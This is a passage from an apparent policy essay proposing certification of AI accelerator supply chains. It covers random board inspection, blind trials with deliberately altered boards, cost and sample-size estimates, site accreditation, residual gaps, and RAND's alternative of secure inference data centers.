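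3. **Testing.** Operators check firmware and attestation on every machine. A laboratory also X-rays a random sample of boards, reads their firmware directly and takes a few accelerators apart.
4. **Blind trials.** A separate team alters some boards and slips them into the sample without telling the inspectors. The certifier publishes how many the inspectors caught.

Each element of this approach has support in earlier work. Glum wants lighter accreditation that commercial factories could accept, and participants in NIST's workshop asked for provenance records and cryptographic identities. Coleman's panel rejected the idea that one must choose between trusted factories and testing. Puschner and colleagues ran something close to a blind trial, asking a team to find hidden mismatches between chips and their design files.

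By a rough estimate, the testing appears affordable. A delivery of 100,000 accelerators would arrive on about 50,000 boards of the Vera Rubin type. If someone had altered 50 of them, a random sample of 3,000 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one. At four hours per inspection, the sample would take 12,000 hours, or about six weeks for 50 technicians. Taking apart 30 accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $900,000 in hardware, compared with $3 billion for the whole delivery, but it would reveal only widespread tampering, such as a change that affected one chip in ten.

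If the inspectors caught all 59 altered boards in a blind trial, the certifier could say with 95 percent confidence that they detect at least 95 percent of alterations of that kind. If they missed one, the trial would need 93 altered boards to support the same claim. The team could use boards whose accelerators had already failed, as long as the inspectors couldn't tell them apart from working ones. The trial would not show whether inspectors could detect kinds of tampering that the team did not think of or could not build, and few teams could build a convincing fake accelerator package.

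Accrediting the sites would cost more and take longer. DMEA's list took well over a decade to reach about 80 suppliers, and Vera Rubin depends on several times as many factories. A certifier would have to start with a few dozen sites and disclose which ones it had left out. Most sites would be abroad, where inspectors need permission from both the company and its government.

The scheme would do little to close the gaps in original designs, memory and packaging, and a technician could still swap a board during a repair after certification. It would also create new risks. Inspectors would handle thousands of boards bound for valuable clusters, and a thief or spy who obtained the complete custody record could see where each board was going.

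As an alternative, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes leaving less to certify by building small, purpose-built facilities with only the functions they need, and with mathematical proofs that critical components behave as designed. RAND says builders could start now with proven technology. But these facilities would run finished models, not train new ones, and RAND accepts that fixed software and limited connections make them unsuitable for general use.

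Manufacturers would also have to agree to certification, and Nvidia can sell every accelerator it makes without a certificate. Drone makers sought clearance because DoD and the grant programs gave them an incentive. One vendor told Kaneshiro that being on the list "increases sales volume." Similar pressure on Nvidia would probably have to come from the few cloud companies and AI developers that buy accelerators by the hundred thousand, but they are competing with one another for early delivery.
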